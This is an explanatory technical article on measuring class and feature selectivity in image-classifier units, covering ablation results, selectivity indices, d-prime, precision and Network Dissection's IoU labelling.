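# Whether findings about class selectivity extend to feature selectivity, and how feature-selective units are found

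## What was found about class-selective units, and what was left open

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "seven". Most image classifiers of the past decade are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in the chain, called weights, until the network gives the right labels for a large collection of example pictures. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, so researchers have to take measurements inside the trained network to learn how it gets from the picture to the label.

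Researchers do much of that measuring one unit at a time. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. A rule called ReLU commonly turns negative totals into zero, so a unit is either inactive or active to some degree. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes in the whole of the layer below and has one activation per picture. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often three by three, across its input and records a result at every position, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map or channel. Researchers usually count the feature map as one unit because a single set of weights produces the whole grid.

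A class is one of the labels a classifier can assign, while a feature is any property of the picture, such as an edge at a certain angle, a colour, the texture of fur or a wheel, whether or not it is also a label. Networks seem to build up from simple features to complicated ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this observation to work from 2014, in which Zeiler and Fergus found edge detection in the early layers of a well-known classifier and more complex patterns deeper in. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, reproduce computer-generated images, each made to maximise a unit's activation. The images look like edges for early units, textures for middle units and objects for the last layer, though some of the images for middle units don't look like anything a person could name.

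Units that respond to one class and little else have had a lot of attention because they are easy to describe. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, nickname them "cat neurons" and contrast them with "confusing neurons" that are active for, say, a burger, a giraffe and a house. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three networks and found little support for the assumption that cat neurons matter most. They tested only class selectivity, which leaves open whether the assumption also fails for units that respond to edges, textures or object parts.

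### The class selectivity index

The test needs a number for how strongly a unit favours one class. Morcos and colleagues borrowed theirs from neuroscience, where researchers use similar indices for brain cells. They showed the network a set of test pictures, averaged each unit's activation over the pictures of each class, and then computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

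Here $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean activation over all the other classes. For a feature map, they first averaged the activation over all positions in the grid.

In a classifier with three equally common classes, a unit might have an average activation of 6 for cats, 2 for dogs and 1 for lorries. The highest average is 6 and the mean of the other two is 1.5, so the index is (6 − 1.5) / (6 + 1.5), or 0.6. The index is 1 for a unit that is active only for cats, and 0 for a unit with the same average for every class. Multiplying all three averages by ten leaves the index at 0.6, so it measures how unevenly the unit responds to the classes, regardless of how strong the responses are.

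A unit with average activations of 6 for cats, 6 for dogs and 0 for lorries separates animals from vehicles perfectly, yet its index is only (6 − 3) / (6 + 3), about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit carrying a little information about every class also gets a low index. For units that never activate, the formula divides zero by zero. Morcos and colleagues give these dead units an index of 0, and Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, get the same result by adding one millionth to the denominator.

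### Ablation

To find out whether a network needs a unit, researchers ablate it, which means they fix its activation at one value for every picture, then run the test pictures through the network again to see what gets worse. In a convolutional layer, they ablate the whole feature map at once. They leave the weights unchanged and, in the basic experiment, don't retrain the network afterwards. Setting a single weight to zero is a different operation, and *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) explicitly warns that results from removing single weights do not carry over to whole units.

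Ablation studies usually fix the unit's activation at zero. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the unit's average activation on a small convolutional network and found that the average did clearly more damage, so they used zero throughout. This may be surprising, because the average is closer to what the next layer normally receives. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also chose zero for their fully connected networks, although they found the average slightly less harmful in a few cases. The choice affects the size of the measured effect, so it matters when comparing two ablation studies.

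A large drop in accuracy after an ablation is fairly easy to interpret: the trained network relied on that unit. A small drop is harder to interpret because the unit may do nothing useful, or it may have a near-copy elsewhere in the layer, so that accuracy falls sharply only when both are removed. Amjad and colleagues give the extreme case of two units with identical outputs, either of which could replace the other if the outgoing weights were adjusted. They also describe the reverse case, in which neither of two on/off units carries any information about the class by itself, but the pair is indispensable because the class depends on whether the two agree. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation cannot show how well a network would have done if it had never had such a unit, because the rest of the network was trained with the unit present.

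### The 2018 experiments

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks of very different sizes. The smallest was trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of grey 28-by-28-pixel images. It had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), each with 128 units in the selectivity experiment. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. It had 2,816 feature maps in total, increasing from 64 in the first layer to 512 in the last. The largest was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with connections that skip over layers, trained on ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes.

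The paper's main subject was not selectivity but why some networks do well on new pictures while others only memorise the ones they trained on. The "single directions" of its title are weighted combinations of a layer's units, the simplest being a single unit. Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from trained networks. Accuracy fell faster in networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, than in networks trained on correct labels. They saw a similar difference without shuffling. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removals better than the five that did worst, which suggested that networks that do well on new pictures depend less on any one unit.

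That led them to batch normalisation, a common step in training that rescales each feature map's values, over a batch of pictures, towards a shared average and spread. Their CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation withstood ablation much better than those without. They also had far fewer class-selective units, and their feature maps scored substantially lower on the index, where a large fraction had scored high without batch normalisation. This hints that selectivity may be harmful, since batch normalisation usually makes networks better. But batch normalisation also changes much else about training, so the drop in selectivity could be a by-product that doesn't affect performance. Morcos and colleagues wrote only that highly selective units *may* be harmful, and this comparison supports little more than that. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later tested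 the question more directly by training networks to have more or less selectivity.

In the central experiment, Morcos and colleagues computed each unit's selectivity index, ablated the unit alone, and recorded how much the test loss rose. (Loss measures error, taking into account how confident the network was.) They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the ranking of units by selectivity with their ranking by increase in loss. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are largely unrelated.

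On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and its importance was 0.095, so more selective units mattered very slightly more, though many highly selective ones could be removed with almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The paper's text gives no coefficient for ImageNet, but removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

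Differences between layers could produce the negative correlation for CIFAR-10 even if selectivity made no difference within any one layer. In these networks, class selectivity rises from the early layers to the late ones, while ablation does more damage in the early layers, so pooling the layers will tend to produce a negative correlation. Morcos and colleagues checked for this by computing the correlation layer by layer. The early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relation. Pooling therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in this network.

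Amjad and colleagues think the pooling matters more than that. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, and removed units in groups, ranked by selectivity or by a related measure of class information. When they ranked all the layers together, they got much the same result as Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately, the selective units were the more important ones, at least in networks that use ReLU. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. However, the link was weak in their networks with batch normalisation, which was standard in the convolutional networks Morcos and colleagues used for their selectivity experiments. Neither study settles the disagreement, but that difference may explain part of it, and so may the removal of units in groups, which avoids the problem of near-copies.

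Ranadive and colleagues later checked the 2018 finding on larger networks. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet and compared removing the most class-selective channels first with removing channels in random order. In the first three of a ResNet-50's four main blocks of layers, random removal did more damage. In the last block, removing the selective channels first did more damage, which is not surprising so close to the output, where the network has to distinguish the classes. The 2018 finding therefore looks fairly solid for the early and middle layers of this kind of network and doubtful near the end. It also concerns performance over all classes together, and Zhou and colleagues objected within months that losing a selective unit can greatly reduce performance on a single class while barely changing the average.

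### The same test with mutual information

The selectivity index gives low scores to units that are informative about several classes, so the important units could be informative despite scoring low. Morcos and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the experiments using mutual information instead of the index. Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.

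The selectivity index and mutual information can rank the same two units in opposite order. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and each unit is either on or off. A unit that is on for only one class has a selectivity index of 1 and about 0.47 bits of mutual information with the class. A unit that is on for five classes and off for the other five has a lower index, 0.38, but more mutual information, 1 bit, because each reading rules out half of the classes.

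Class selectivity and mutual information can also diverge in real networks. Batch normalisation lowered class selectivity but raised the mutual information in the feature maps. Morcos and colleagues take this to mean that batch normalisation discourages feature maps that concentrate on one class and encourages those that carry information about several. Mutual information did little better than the class selectivity index at predicting how much an ablation would harm performance. It was generally a poor predictor too, though the results were somewhat less consistent, with signs of a relation in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

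Class selectivity does not predict how much a unit matters, but Morcos and colleagues point to a simple measure that does so fairly well, the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the unit's filter. Engineers use this sum to decide which parts of a network they can cut to make it smaller. Class selectivity had no correlation with the sum in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

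Mutual information, as Morcos and colleagues computed it, addresses one limitation of the selectivity index but leaves a larger one, because it still measures only information about the class. Consider a unit that responds to vertical edges, which we can suppose are equally common in pictures of cats, dogs and lorries. Its average activation might be 3 for each class, which gives a selectivity index of 0. If its activations also have the same distribution in every class, its mutual information with the class is 0 too. Yet an experimenter who varied the angle of an edge would find the unit highly selective.

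### What the authors said about features

Morcos and colleagues mention this limit twice. Just after defining the index, they note that a class can be seen as a highly abstract feature, which implies that their results may generalise to feature selectivity, but they say they did not examine this. In the closing discussion they are more guarded and write that "it is unclear whether these results will generalize to feature-selective directions".

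The findings about class selectivity could plausibly extend to feature selectivity. "Contains a cat" is a property of a picture just as "contains fur" is, and the index can be computed with labels the network wasn't trained on. If a unit that responds to cats can be dispensable because other units together carry the same information, the same could easily be true of a unit that responds to fur. Classes and features are also harder to distinguish near the output, where units respond to whole objects.

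The edge unit shows why the finding about class selectivity doesn't automatically extend to feature selectivity. It would have counted as unselective, or "confusing", in the 2018 experiments, where such units mattered as much as the selective ones, or more in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. They may matter because many of them are selective for features that later layers depend on, in which case the class result would be true but its extension to features would be false. It is equally possible that feature selectivity also fails to predict how much a unit matters. The 2018 measurements are consistent with both possibilities because their only labels are class labels. The class finding is also firmest in the early and middle layers, where classes are the least natural way to describe what the units respond to.

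Morcos and colleagues considered one piece of evidence about features. In 2017, Bau and colleagues had counted the units in various networks that were selective for concepts, meaning features that people have named and marked in a set of images. Networks with more of these units did better on a separate task of recognising human actions. This could mean that feature-selective units are useful, but Morcos and colleagues were not convinced, because the comparison used absolute counts across networks of different sizes and depths. If a fixed share of units is concept-selective, a bigger network will have more of them, and it may do better simply because it is bigger. The objection seems right, and it applies to any comparison between whole networks that does not go on to remove the selective units.

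Researchers are still studying this question. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) cites the 2018 result as the starting point for a test on radar-image noise, which is a feature rather than a class.

To answer this question for features in general, researchers first need a selectivity index defined for features instead of classes. This is difficult because a picture belongs to one class but may contain fur, grass and a dozen edges at the same time. They then have to find the units that score high, which is harder than it is for classes because every test picture comes with a class label, but almost none comes with a list of its textures and parts. They also have to check the label each unit receives, since a unit labeled "fur" may respond just as strongly to carpet, and ablating it would then not test the importance of a fur-selective unit.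 Only then can they run the ablation, and they have to compare feature-selective units with other units in the same layer, because differences in depth could otherwise produce the result.

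## Putting a feature in the place of a class, and choosing a score

Morcos and colleagues suggested that a class is just a very abstract feature. If so, an experimenter could rerun the 2018 experiments with feature labels in place of class labels. The class selectivity index can be computed from feature labels, but classes and features differ in ways that change what it means. A unit that detects a feature perfectly can get almost any value of the index.

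### Any division of the pictures will do

Nothing in the formula for the index depends on what the classifier was trained to output, so any rule for sorting pictures into groups will do. Someone who sorts the test pictures into those with wheels and those without can compute

$$\text{wheel index} = \frac{\mu_{wheels} - \mu_{no\ wheels}}{\mu_{wheels} + \mu_{no\ wheels}}$$

A unit that averages 6 on pictures with wheels and 2 on pictures without has a wheel index of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. If the unit's average is higher on pictures without wheels, the index is negative, so this version runs from −1 to 1. The class index can't fall below 0 because the experimenter always puts the class with the highest average first.

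Neuroscientists used indices of this kind to measure selectivity for features before anyone applied them to the classes of an image classifier. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* (2017) traces one to Moody and colleagues, who measured how strongly cells in the visual cortex prefer one direction of motion out of eight. Their formula differs from the one Morcos and colleagues used, but it ranks units in the same order. Let $m$ be a unit's mean response to the other conditions divided by its highest response. Moody's index then equals $1 - m$ and the class selectivity index equals $(1 - m)/(1 + m)$, and both fall as $m$ rises. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so the 2018 correlations would have been the same with either formula.

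*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* (2020) also applies the two-group version to artificial networks. It compares each unit's average response to 50 photographs of faces with its average response to 50 photographs of other objects, and counts the unit as face-selective if the index exceeds 1/3. At an index of 1/3, the unit responds twice as strongly to faces. The experimenters first subtracted the unit's response to a blank picture, which can make an average negative. With averages of 3 and −1, for example, the formula would give 2, although the index normally can't exceed 1. They therefore set the index to 1 or −1 whenever the two averages had opposite signs.

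### Where features and classes part ways

Unlike classes, features overlap, so an experimenter has to take one feature at a time and compare the pictures that have it with the pictures that don't.

Overlap between features also produces misleading scores. Suppose 50 out of 100 pictures show wheels, and 40 of those 50 also show a road, as do 10 of the pictures without wheels. A unit that responds 1 to wheels and 0 to everything else will average 0.8 on the road pictures and 0.2 on the rest. Its road index is 0.6, although roads have no effect on it. The experimenter can detect the mistake by looking only at the pictures with wheels, because there the unit averages 1 with or without a road. But this check needs pictures that have one feature and lack the other, which are hard to find for some pairs of features.

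Experimenters can make the missing pictures themselves. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), they filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the texture of a different object, so that shape and texture belonged to different classes. The experiment tested whole networks, but the same pictures would separate texture from shape for a single unit. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), units selective for gazania flowers responded more to intact photographs of the flowers than to scrambled ones, and no more to the scrambled ones than to other classes. These units were therefore selective for the whole flower rather than for its local parts.

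A class label applies to a whole picture, while a wheel or a patch of fur takes up only a region of it. Morcos and colleagues averaged each feature map over all its positions before computing the index, which can make a unit that responds to a small feature look less selective than it is. For example, a feature map of 14 by 14 positions might have an activation of 10 at four positions covering a wheel and 0.1 everywhere else. Its average is 0.30 for a picture with the wheel and 0.10 without, so the wheel index is only 0.50. Using the highest activation in the map instead of the average gives an index of 0.98. Averaging doesn't lower the index if the rest of the map is exactly zero, since the index doesn't depend on the strength of the response. With any background activity, though, averaging gives an advantage to features that fill the picture, such as grass, over small parts such as wheels.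 Scores that compare the active region with a labelled region, such as intersection over union (IoU), avoid this problem.

The network is also trained to output classes. The last layer has one unit per class, and training pushes each unit to respond only to its own class. *Selectivity considered harmful* leaves this layer out of its measurements because the layer's units are class-selective by definition. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* (2023) explains mathematically how this pressure can reach an inner layer. In its simplified network, a category selectivity index starts near zero and becomes positive as the network learns to tell the categories apart. Training does not directly reward a unit for detecting wheels. A network may learn a wheel detector because it helps to classify cars and lorries, but it may also classify them without one.

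This difference is real but easy to overstate. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) reports many units selective for the curvature of an object's outline in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The experimenters measured this with simple shapes that were not in AlexNet's training data, and curvature was not one of its classes. Selectivity for a class can even arise without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in networks with random weights. A high index for a class or a feature therefore doesn't show that training produced the selectivity.

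After an ablation, an experimenter can count how many cat images the network misclassifies. Errors on wheels can't be counted this way, because the network has no output for wheels. Losing a wheel detector affects the results only indirectly, through the accuracy on cars, lorries and other classes with wheels.

### A perfect wheel detector in a class study

Because one feature can be shared by many classes, the class index can be badly wrong for a unit that detects a feature. Suppose a unit responds 1 to every picture with wheels and 0 to every other picture, and that wheels appear in every picture of some classes and in no picture of the rest. The unit's wheel index is 1.

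With ten classes, five of them wheeled, the highest class average is 1. Of the other nine classes, four average 1 and five average 0, so their mean is 4/9. The class index is (1 − 4/9) / (1 + 4/9), or 0.385. With 1,000 classes, 50 of them wheeled, the mean over the other 999 classes is only 49/999, or about 0.05, and the class index rises to 0.91. For $C$ classes of which $k$ have the feature, the class index of a perfect detector is

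$$\frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}$$

| Classes | Classes with wheels | Class index | Wheel index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.385 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 1 |

A feature detector's class selectivity index depends mostly on the share of classes that have the feature. If half of the classes have it, the index is between 0.3 and 0.4, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. A detector for a rare feature, such as a beak, will look highly class-selective in a large and varied dataset, while a detector for a common one, such as a straight edge, will look unselective.

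A study of class selectivity can therefore count some perfect feature detectors as selective and others as unselective. If feature detectors are especially important to a network, ablating the selective units may then do about as much damage as ablating the unselective ones. The study would find no relation between class selectivity and importance, even though feature selectivity predicted importance well.

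### Colour and texture units that look class-selective

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take a feature-selective unit for a class-selective one. Suppose that fire engines are the only red things in a dataset. A unit that responds only to red will have a class index of 1, and an experimenter will call it a fire-engine unit. Testing the unit on another red object, such as a tomato, would reveal the mistake, but the dataset contains no other red objects.

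Networks readily learn such shortcuts. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* (2024) trained several standard networks on artificial images in which an object's class could be identified either from its shape or from its colour or texture. The trained networks classified images almost perfectly when only colour or texture was informative, but performed at the chance level of 50% when only shape was. (One network reached 51% on one set of images, which the paper does not take as real sensitivity to shape.) When shape and colour or texture indicated different classes, the networks nearly always followed colour or texture. A unit that separates the two classes in such a network is therefore presumably selective for colour or texture, however high its class index. Photographs rarely contain such a reliable shortcut, so the problem should be milder in networks trained on them.

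Some units in a network trained on photographs look suspicious for the same reason. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) scored the units of VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. They list a highly class-selective "digital clock" unit in the second layer and a "ladybug" unit in the fifth. But a second-layer unit receives a patch of only 27 by 27 pixels, too small for most clocks in ImageNet photographs. The clock unit probably responds to something like a bright bar on a dark background, which digital clocks have more of than any other class in the dataset.

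### Hits, false alarms and precision

Even when the pictures are divided correctly, the index can mislead because it compares averages. Suppose a unit's response is 1 for five of the 100 pictures in a class and 0 for every other picture. Its average is 0.05 for that class and 0 for the others, so the index is (0.05 − 0) / (0.05 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value, even though the unit does not respond to 95 of the 100 pictures. It may be responding to something that only those five share, such as an unusual background.

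This shows up in the hit rate, also called recall, which is the share of pictures with the feature that turn the unit on. Here it is 5%. The unit counts as "on" when its activation is above a threshold the experimenter picks. The false-alarm rate is the share of pictures without the feature that turn the unit on. Precision is the share of pictures that have the feature among those that turn the unit on, so it depends on both rates and on how common the feature is.

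The table compares four imaginary units on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show the feature. The threshold is 0.85. Mutual information here concerns the presence of the feature, not the class.

| The unit's response | Index | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to all 100 pictures with the feature, 0 to the rest | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.47 bits |
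| 1 to five of the 100, 0 to the rest | 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0.02 bits |
| 1 to 90 of the 100 and to 90 of the other 900, 0 to the rest | 0.80 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 0.9 to all 100, 0.8 to the rest | 0.06 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.47 bits |

The last unit separates the pictures perfectly, but its index is only 0.06 because its activation is high for every picture. Whether a low score is appropriate depends on the study's purpose. The score is misleading if the study is about what the network can use, because later layers can subtract the constant part of the activation and recover a perfect signal.

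A related score, d-prime, avoids this problem. It divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of the activations within each group:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{with} - \mu_{without}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{with} + \sigma^2_{without})/2}}$$

A unit whose activations average 2 in one group and 1 in the other has an index of 0.33, however much the activations vary within each group. Its d-prime is 10 if the standard deviation within each group is 0.1, but 0.5 if it is 2, because the groups then overlap heavily. Adding 10 to every activation lowers the index to 0.04 and doesn't change d-prime. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* (2023) reports that the two scores give similar results on a simulated map of the visual cortex, so the choice between them won't always matter.

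One can also compute d-prime from hit and false-alarm rates, which suits features that occur together. *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* (2014) uses this version for networks trained to recognise written words. Every word contains several letters and letter pairs, so the experimenters scored each unit separately for each letter, pair and triple at each position. They counted a unit as selective for a letter if it was mostly active for words with that letter and mostly inactive for words without it.

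Mutual information also handles the table's cases sensibly, but it has drawbacks as a score for features. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Reveal the Formation of Shared Representations* (2020) points out that the mutual information between a unit and a set of ten digits sums up the unit's selectivity in one number without identifying which digit the unit prefers. The problem is milder with a single feature, but a unit that switches off for fur still gets the same score as one that switches on. The maximum score also depends on how common the feature is. It is 1 bit for a feature present in half of the pictures, but only 0.08 bits for a feature present in 1% of them. An experimenter who ranks units by raw mutual information will therefore favour detectors of common features, unless they divide each score by its maximum.

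### The scores compared on AlexNet

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of score matters in a real network. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They scored 5,210 units in the last convolutional layer and the two hidden fully connected layers above it. All the scores measured selectivity for classes, but the problems the researchers found also apply to features.

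The scores disagreed widely. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Gale and colleagues defined a unit's precision as the largest share of any one class among the 60 photographs that activated it most. The hidden unit with the highest index of all, 0.94, had only 11 photographs of its preferred class among the 100 that activated it most, and another unit, with an index of 0.93, had only one.

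Across units, the index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision, 0.14 with informedness (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best threshold), and 0.09 with the hit rate at a threshold strict enough for 95% precision. With correlations this low, a unit's rank on one score is a poor guide to its rank on another. So even if an ablation study finds no link between the index and importance, importance could still be linked to hit rate or informedness.

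Gale and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to zero activations. Many units output zero for most photographs, so the average over the other 999 classes is tiny, and a few strong responses can raise a class's average far above it. This can happen for several classes at once. One unit had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top photographs was orangutans. In the layer with the 1,487 high-scoring units, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best.

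*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) uses a stricter rule that such a unit would fail. It counts a unit as face-selective only if separate statistical tests show that the unit responds more to faces than to each of the other categories, which were scenes, bodies, objects, written characters and scrambled pictures.

A unit can have high precision and still miss most of the class. One AlexNet unit had an index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 photographs showed monarch butterflies. It counts as a monarch detector by a 2015 standard, which requires a precision above 0.75. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the photographs, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold with the highest informedness, and found that over 99% of the photographs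 above it were not monarchs. They conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors.

The 5% hit rate is a serious objection to calling this unit a monarch detector, but the 99% partly reflects how rare monarchs are. A unit that responded to 90% of the monarchs and 10% of everything else would be on for about 1,100 monarchs and 72,000 other photographs in this collection, so more than 98% of the photographs that turned it on would be something else. In a collection with equal numbers of monarchs and other photographs, that share would be only 10%. The false-alarm rate is 10% in both collections, so it is better for comparing features that differ in how common they are.

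Gale and colleagues think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If so, many of its false alarms may be correct responses to that feature. The unit could then score poorly for the class but well for the feature, though nobody can compute the feature score without knowing what the feature is.

Gale and colleagues also tested units that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors by IoU. Some of these came from VGG-16, a network trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and forests, so in that network "bus" is a feature and not a class. One of the two units tied for the highest IoU score averaged 157.6 on bus photographs and 15.2 on the rest, an index of 0.82. Buses made up 53 of its top 100 photographs, which they consider too few for a bus detector. However, only 300 of the 100,000 test photographs were labelled as buses, so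 53 in 100 is more than 170 times what chance would give. Each photograph also had only one label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" would have counted as a false alarm. The unit is clearly selective for buses or something common in pictures of them, though it is far from a perfect detector. Some units in other networks did much worse, including one that had the highest IoU score for buses in its network but no buses among its top 100 photographs.

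### Scores made for colour and orientation

Nearly every picture has some colour and edges at many angles, so pictures don't divide naturally into groups "with" and "without" colour or orientation, and researchers have built special scores for these features. To score colour in VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated a unit most, giving more weight to patches with stronger responses. If the patches share a colour, the average keeps it; otherwise it turns greyish. The colour index is the angle between the main direction of colour variation in this average picture and the axis from black to white, divided by 90 degrees. It is 0 for a picture that varies only in brightness and 1 for one that varies only in colour.

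They also used their own class index, which is based on how many classes appear among the top patches. With $N$ patches from $M$ classes, it is $(N - M)/(N - 1)$, so 100 patches from one class give 1 and 100 patches from 40 classes give 0.61. It uses only the top patches, so, like precision, it doesn't measure how many pictures of the class the unit misses.

A study of class selectivity would find few selective units in the early layers of this network, where colour-selective units are most common. About 40% of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with 30% in the second and around 20% in deeper layers. Class selectivity was almost absent in the earliest layers. About 5% of the units in the third layer were fairly class-selective, and by the fifth layer more than half had a class index above 0.6. The network as a whole depends on colour, since its error rate on a set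 of ImageNet photographs rose from 27.5% to 51.1% when Rafegas and colleagues converted them to grey. That result doesn't show whether the network relies on its colour-selective units.

Because the colour index uses photographs, it can be high for a unit that detects only shape. If a unit detects the shape of a tomato, the patches it responds to most strongly will be mostly red, because most tomatoes are red, even if it responds just as well to a grey tomato. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* (2023) describes another index by Rafegas and colleagues, which compares a unit's responses to colour and greyscale pictures. This is the better test because it changes the colour without changing the shape.

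Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, also used artificially altered versions of ImageNet photographs, and they suggest that the two properties are often inseparable. In deeper layers, they found colour strongly entangled with the shapes of object parts, such as a car's wheel. A unit labelled "wheel" may therefore respond less to a wheel of an unusual colour, and the with-and-without comparison won't show this unless the test pictures include such wheels.

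Orientation is easier to isolate, because experimenters can draw striped patterns, called gratings, at any angle. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2025) measured each first-layer unit's response to gratings at eight angles, shifting the stripes at each angle to find the position with the strongest response. It then treated each response as an arrow, with its direction set by the grating's angle and its length by the size of the response, and added the eight arrows together. In the usual version of this method, gratings at right angles to each other get opposite arrows. The score is the length of the combined arrow divided by the sum of the responses. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all eight angles, because the arrows cancel out, and 1 for a unit that responds to only one angle.

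Gratings rule out the confusion between wheels and roads because only the angle changes. Orientation is also one of the few features for which someone has ranked units and removed them (Ukita, 2018). But nobody can draw "fur" or "wheel" as cleanly as a grating. To study such features, researchers depend on photographs in which people have marked where each texture or part appears, and they have to deal with whatever else the photographs contain.

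If an ablation study of such features uses the two-group index, its results will be easy to compare with those of 2018, but it should also report each unit's hit and false-alarm rates. Otherwise a unit that responds to only five of a hundred pictures of fur, and to no pictures without fur, will count as perfectly fur-selective. If removing that unit does no harm, the experiment will seem to show that fur detectors don't matter.

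## Matching units to labelled textures, parts and objects

The best-known collection of such photographs is Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues built it from five older collections to label the units of convolutional networks automatically (*Network Dissection*, 2017). Their method, also called Network Dissection, compares the region where a unit is active with the region each concept covers.

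Broden has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. The paper gives the total as 1,197, but these counts add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture. A program gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position such as "left", and kept only labels with at least ten pictures. The average material appears in 1,703 pictures, the average texture in 140 and the average scene in 38.

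### How a unit gets its label

Bau and colleagues run every Broden picture through a trained network and record each unit's feature maps. They then give each unit its own threshold, set so that the unit's activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. In a 14 by 14 map, this is about one position per picture on average. Because the thresholds are separate, a unit that is strongly active everywhere has no advantage over a weak one.

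Feature maps are much coarser than pictures. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the values between neighbouring positions, and keep the region at or above the threshold. This region is the unit's mask. They compare the mask with each concept by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

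Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ in picture $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region with label $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include only pictures that have at least one label of the same kind as $c$, so a picture without texture labels doesn't lower a unit's IoU with a texture label. Bau and colleagues give each unit the label with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

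Suppose a unit's mask has 2,000 pixels over the whole dataset, wheels cover 3,000 pixels, and 250 pixels are in both. The union is 2,000 + 3,000 − 250 = 4,750 pixels, so the IoU is 250 / 4,750, or 0.053, and the unit counts as a wheel detector, even though only an eighth of its mask is on wheels and the mask covers a twelfth of the wheel area.

This match is weak but far better than chance. If the 2,000 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has 400,000 pixels and wheels cover 0.75% of them. A randomly placed mask of the same size would share about 15 pixels with the wheels, so this unit's overlap is about 17 times what chance would give. Other units match better, and the project page for Bau and colleagues' *Network Dissection* shows some with an IoU as high as 0.293.

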